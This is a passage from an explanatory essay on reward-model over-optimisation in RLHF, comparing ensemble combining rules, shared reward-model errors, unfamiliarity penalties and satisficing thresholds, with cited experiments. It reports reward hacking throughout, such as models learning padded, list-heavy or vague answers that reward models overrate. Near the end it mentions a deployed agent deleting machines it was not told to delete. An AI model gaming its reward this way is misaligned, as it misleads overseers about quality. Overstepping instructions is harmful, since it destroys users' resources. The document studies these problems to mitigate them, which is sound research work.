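Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show why a small error can have a large effect. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results, where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer one time in a thousand. The answer is no better than the others, but the reward model overrates it by 5 points. With λ at 2, the optimised model gives this answer 1.2% of the time. The share rises to 13% with λ at 1 and to 96% with λ at 0.5.

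### Why reward models disagree

Reward models trained on the same judgements can still score new answers differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this by training five language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then made five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

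The 25 reward models performed almost identically on familiar data. The largest ones predicted people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Disagreement also grew during RLHF, because the language model moved towards answers unlike those that people had judged. The judgements provided as little information about such answers as the training maps in Lavaland did about lava.

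### Rules for combining the scores

A set of reward models used together is an ensemble. If the scores are r₁ to rₖ, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine them:

- mean = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- worst case = the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ
- penalised mean = mean − λ × variance of r₁, …, rₖ

Here λ sets the weight on disagreement. Using the mean is the same as averaging with equal probabilities, and using the worst case is the same as applying maximin to each answer separately. Liampas's cautious planner used the penalised mean. Like a mix of averaging and CVaR, this rule lowers the average score somewhat to protect against bad cases.

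Suppose three reward models score a plain answer and a flawed one:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Penalised mean (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Flawed | 13 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | −2 |

The flawed answer scores highly under model 1 because of a fault in that model. This one score is enough to make the mean favour the flawed answer, while the other two rules choose the plain answer. Minimax regret would choose the flawed answer, because it falls at most 2 points short of the best score under any model, while the plain answer falls 7 points short under model 1. An excessively high score from one model does not help an answer under maximin, but under minimax regret it counts against the alternatives. That is reasonable if model 1 has detected a merit that the others missed, but it is a serious weakness when the usual fault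 is overrating.

As in the disk-space example, the worst case depends on each reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed learning a separate reward for each group of people with similar preferences, then maximising the average reward of the group that does worst. This applies maximin to the whole policy instead of to each answer, so a group's high score on one prompt can offset its low score on another. The rewards are also more like the interests of different people than rival guesses about one intended goal, so a low score for one group is a real loss even if every reward model is accurate.

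Finally, a developer can maximise one reward, such as helpfulness, and require only a minimum level of others, such as harmlessness. This applies satisficing only to the secondary goals.

### What five reward models add

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in RLHF for language models. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, which shared their pretraining and differed only in the seed for the later training. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of these labels to imitate the rate at which people disagree.

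The experiments with the 44-million-parameter reward models involved selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimisation, but using its worst-case score or penalised mean did not.

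In RLHF, those two rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which made the language model clearly worse. Larger reward models and more data also helped, and ensembles added a further gain.

The test was favourable to ensembles in one respect. The labels came from the gold model, with mistakes added at random, so the reward models had no systematic human bias to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used people's actual judgements and got less encouraging results. They compared ensembles of five that differed in pretraining with ensembles of five that differed only in later training. The table gives the share of prompts for which the selected summary beat one from the original model, according to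 a larger reward model:

| Selection by 3-billion-parameter reward models | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90% |

Which reward models were combined mattered more than the rule for combining them. Averaging their scores usually performed best or close to it, and using the lowest score did worse than the alternatives. The more cautious rules had a slight advantage only for summaries scored by the smaller reward models. Cautious rules rely on disagreement between the reward models, but models with the same pretraining often made the same mistakes.

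In many RLHF runs, quality fell while the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models, still often with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and least with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward model can miss the same faults. A second evaluator, a language model that had never seen that data, detected more of the declines in quality than the larger reward model did.

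Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model of 1.3 billion parameters three output layers. This model protected against over-optimisation about as well as three full reward models, and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. But its three outputs share almost the entire network, so they probably share more errors than three full models would.

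### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults that even their most varied ensembles did not prevent, because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were in list form, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied much longer passages from the original post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

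The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extend the same pattern. For instance, if people slightly preferred longer summaries, each reward model may learn to score longer summaries higher, even when they are far longer than any that people saw.

Suppose the language model in the earlier example produces a third answer, padded with repetition, that the three reward models score at 10, 9 and 11. Its mean score is 10, its worst case is 9 and its penalised mean is about 9.7. Its largest regret is 3, compared with 7 for each of the other answers. All four rules now choose it, even if people would value it at only 3.

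A more cautious formula would not solve this. Each score is the sum of three parts:

score from model i = real quality + shared error + model i's own error

The disagreement between reward models depends only on the errors they don't share. If the padded answer were better by exactly the amount of the shared error, the models would produce the same scores. A rule that uses only those scores must make the same choice in both situations, so it cannot be right in both. This applies to averaging, maximin, CVaR, minimax regret and robust satisficing. It also explains why Mindermann and colleagues' agent became confident but still did badly when its list of hypotheses left out the intended reward.

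Adding more models of the same kind doesn't remove the errors they share either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, a language model optimised for the mean of its n members approaches the result of optimising for the average reward model, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The language model therefore learns any bias in the average reward model. Suppose each model's error on an answer has a standard deviation of 1, and half of the variance is common to all the models. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.77, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.71.

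The harm a shared error can do depends partly on how many outcomes are fully acceptable. In the finite model of Cross and colleagues, if people regard no state as perfect, a check that tolerates an error on just one state can pass a goal that leads to the worst outcome. If people regard 9 of 100 states as perfect and assign at least three different values, such a goal can pass only if the check tolerates errors on 10 states. Shared errors are therefore less dangerous in a task with many equally good solutions than in one where people would always prefer something slightly better.

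### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Information from outside the set of reward models can reveal an error that the scores conceal. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unfamiliar each answer is. They train a small network to predict the internal activity of a reward model on typical answers. Its predictions are accurate for similar answers and poor for unusual ones. In best-of-n selection, they subtract a multiple of this prediction error from the reward:

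cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error

The formula looks like the penalised mean but needs only one reward model. It would lower the score of a strange answer even if ten reward models agreed about that answer.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model on problems with known correct answers, so the evaluation did not depend on another reward model. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

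| Test | Reward alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On BigBench-Hard, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 answers worked very badly, and choosing the most familiar one worked far better. On both harder tests, using the reward model made the selection worse than using familiarity alone. A case from GSM8K may help explain this. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 and a short, correct one 976th. With the penalty, the short solution ranked first and the long one 996th.

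Part of this gain came from a preference for answers in the required format, which the long solution did not follow. The penalty would also lower the score of a correct solution that used an unusual method, much as worst-case planning would make the robot in Lavaland leave a pot of gold alone. And it may not prevent faults such as overusing lists, because each list looks ordinary on its own.

Enlarging the small network made it predict the reward model's activity more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, because it could then also predict the activity on unusual answers. Predicting a random network's activity instead of the reward model's worked much less well.

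Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also reduces rewards that seem unreliable. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and collects ratings from several simulated annotators. It gives the reward less weight where either the estimates or the annotators disagree among themselves. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds and kept simulated walking robots closer to the intended goal. The method remained safe when Singha added up to 30% noise to the ratings.

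Those experiments did not include language models. The method also assumes that errors in the reward are larger where uncertainty is higher. Random noise fits this assumption because it makes annotators disagree. The assumption would fail if an annotation guide led everyone to reward long answers, because the annotators would agree on the mistake.

### Minimax regret around one reward model

A developer can also consider hypotheses beyond the reward models that training produces. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from one reward model and consider every set of scores for a prompt that differs from the model's scores by a total of at most δ. The correct scores may be among these even if every reward model the developer could train would make the same mistake, provided the mistake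 is no larger than δ.

Suppose a reward model scores three answers 3, 2 and 0, and the errors in these scores total at most 2. Maximin gives each of the top two answers half the time, which guarantees an average true score of 1.5. Always giving the top answer would guarantee only 1, because the whole error could be in its score. Minimax regret gives the top answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. Its average is at most 0.75 below the best policy's, while maximin's could be 1.5 below. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, even if its scores are wrong, minimax regret does at least as well as maximin.

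A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the training method uses a sample of them. It adds a bonus to answers that score well but that the model rarely gives, which stops the model from concentrating on a single answer. In the best version, δ grows as the language model moves away from its original behaviour, because the reward model is then less reliable.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and measured quality with a separate gold reward model. The table shows the largest improvement in the gold score that several methods reached during training, averaged over five runs:

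| Training method | Best improvement |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard method with one reward model | 1.27 |
| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 |
| Minimax regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, penalised mean | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Maximin | 0.79 |

This is the most direct comparison of minimax regret and maximin for language models, because both used the same reward model and the same information about δ. The large gap fits the theory that maximin gives up too much of what the reward model gets right. Minimax regret's advantage over ordinary training is smaller and depends on the version used, since the simpler version did worse than both standard methods. The ensembles also did worse than both, contrary to what Coste and colleagues found.

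The gold model also helped to set δ and the other settings, so the method was partly tuned to the same standard used to evaluate it. A developer would need reliable human judgements to do this tuning. The table shows each method at its best point in training. Quality could still decline under every method if training went on too long, and a developer without a gold model might not notice.

### A threshold for harmlessness

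*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing as a language model writes, without retraining it. The method, SITAlign, maximises one reward and requires each secondary reward to reach a threshold on average. At each step it takes ten likely next words or word fragments, estimates how each would affect the finished answer's rewards, and adjusts the probability of choosing each one. The weight on a secondary reward rises when the answer is likely to miss that reward's threshold and falls to zero when the threshold is easy to meet.

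The case for a threshold came from a small test. A reward model scored answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers argue that above that level there is little reason to give up helpfulness for a higher harmlessness score.

In the main test, SITAlign's answers had to be at least as harmless as the original model's half the time, as judged by GPT-4. SITAlign met this requirement and beat a method that maximises a weighted sum of the two rewards by 22.3% on helpfulness, though the weighted sum produced more harmless answers. When the main goal was helpfulness and the secondary one was humour, SITAlign's advantage was about 10%.

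The experiment shows that a threshold can preserve helpfulness that a weighted sum would lose, but it doesn't show that a threshold makes a model safer. Because the threshold applies to the average score, a model could meet it with half of its answers scoring −2 and half −22, even though lower-scoring answers are much more often harmful. For serious harms, a developer would need to set a minimum score for each answer or limit how often answers fall below it.

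SITAlign also treats each reward as a correct measure of a separate goal. If the harmlessness model overrates a dangerous answer, that answer can pass the harmlessness threshold. The threshold removes the incentive to raise the harmlessness score beyond it, which might reduce over-optimisation of that score, but the helpfulness score has no such limit. The researchers leave the effect on over-optimisation open.

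### Evidence from deployed systems

Some developers have used rules of this kind to train models they released. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, combined by a threshold rule that gives safety priority. During training, an answer received its safety score if the prompt was risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 describes training with weight-averaged reward models, which merge the parameters of several networks into one. This resembles taking the mean of the networks' scores but takes less compute. Neither document establishes what the leading models of 2026 use or compares its rule with the alternatives in real use.

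Watching deployed agents can show how often and in what circumstances they overreach. It can also reveal faults that no test anticipated, such as an agent deleting other machines in place of the ones it was told to delete. It reveals much less about the decision rule behind the behaviour. That agent would delete the same machines whether it acted on the most likely reading of its instructions, averaged over several readings and found deletion best, or had learned from a reward model that favoured finished tasks and never considered another reading.

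Comparing two released models doesn't isolate the effect of the rule either, because the models also differ in data, size and training. A randomised trial would isolate it, and the risk limits that Duffey proposes would suit such a trial because a check outside the model can apply them without retraining it. A company could switch the check on for a random half of its sessions and compare the results with those from the other half.

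The trial would have to be large, because serious overreach is rare. Suppose it happens in 0.05% of sessions and the check halves this rate. The company would need about 94,000 sessions in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Smaller samples can be falsely reassuring, since even after 3,000 sessions without an incident, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%.

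The incidents also have to be identified, usually by another AI model because there are so many sessions. If that model was trained on the same kind of judgements as the agent's reward model, it may rate the same mistakes highly, as the larger reward model did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. User complaints and checks of what happened to users' files would provide more independent evidence, but only of damage that somebody notices.
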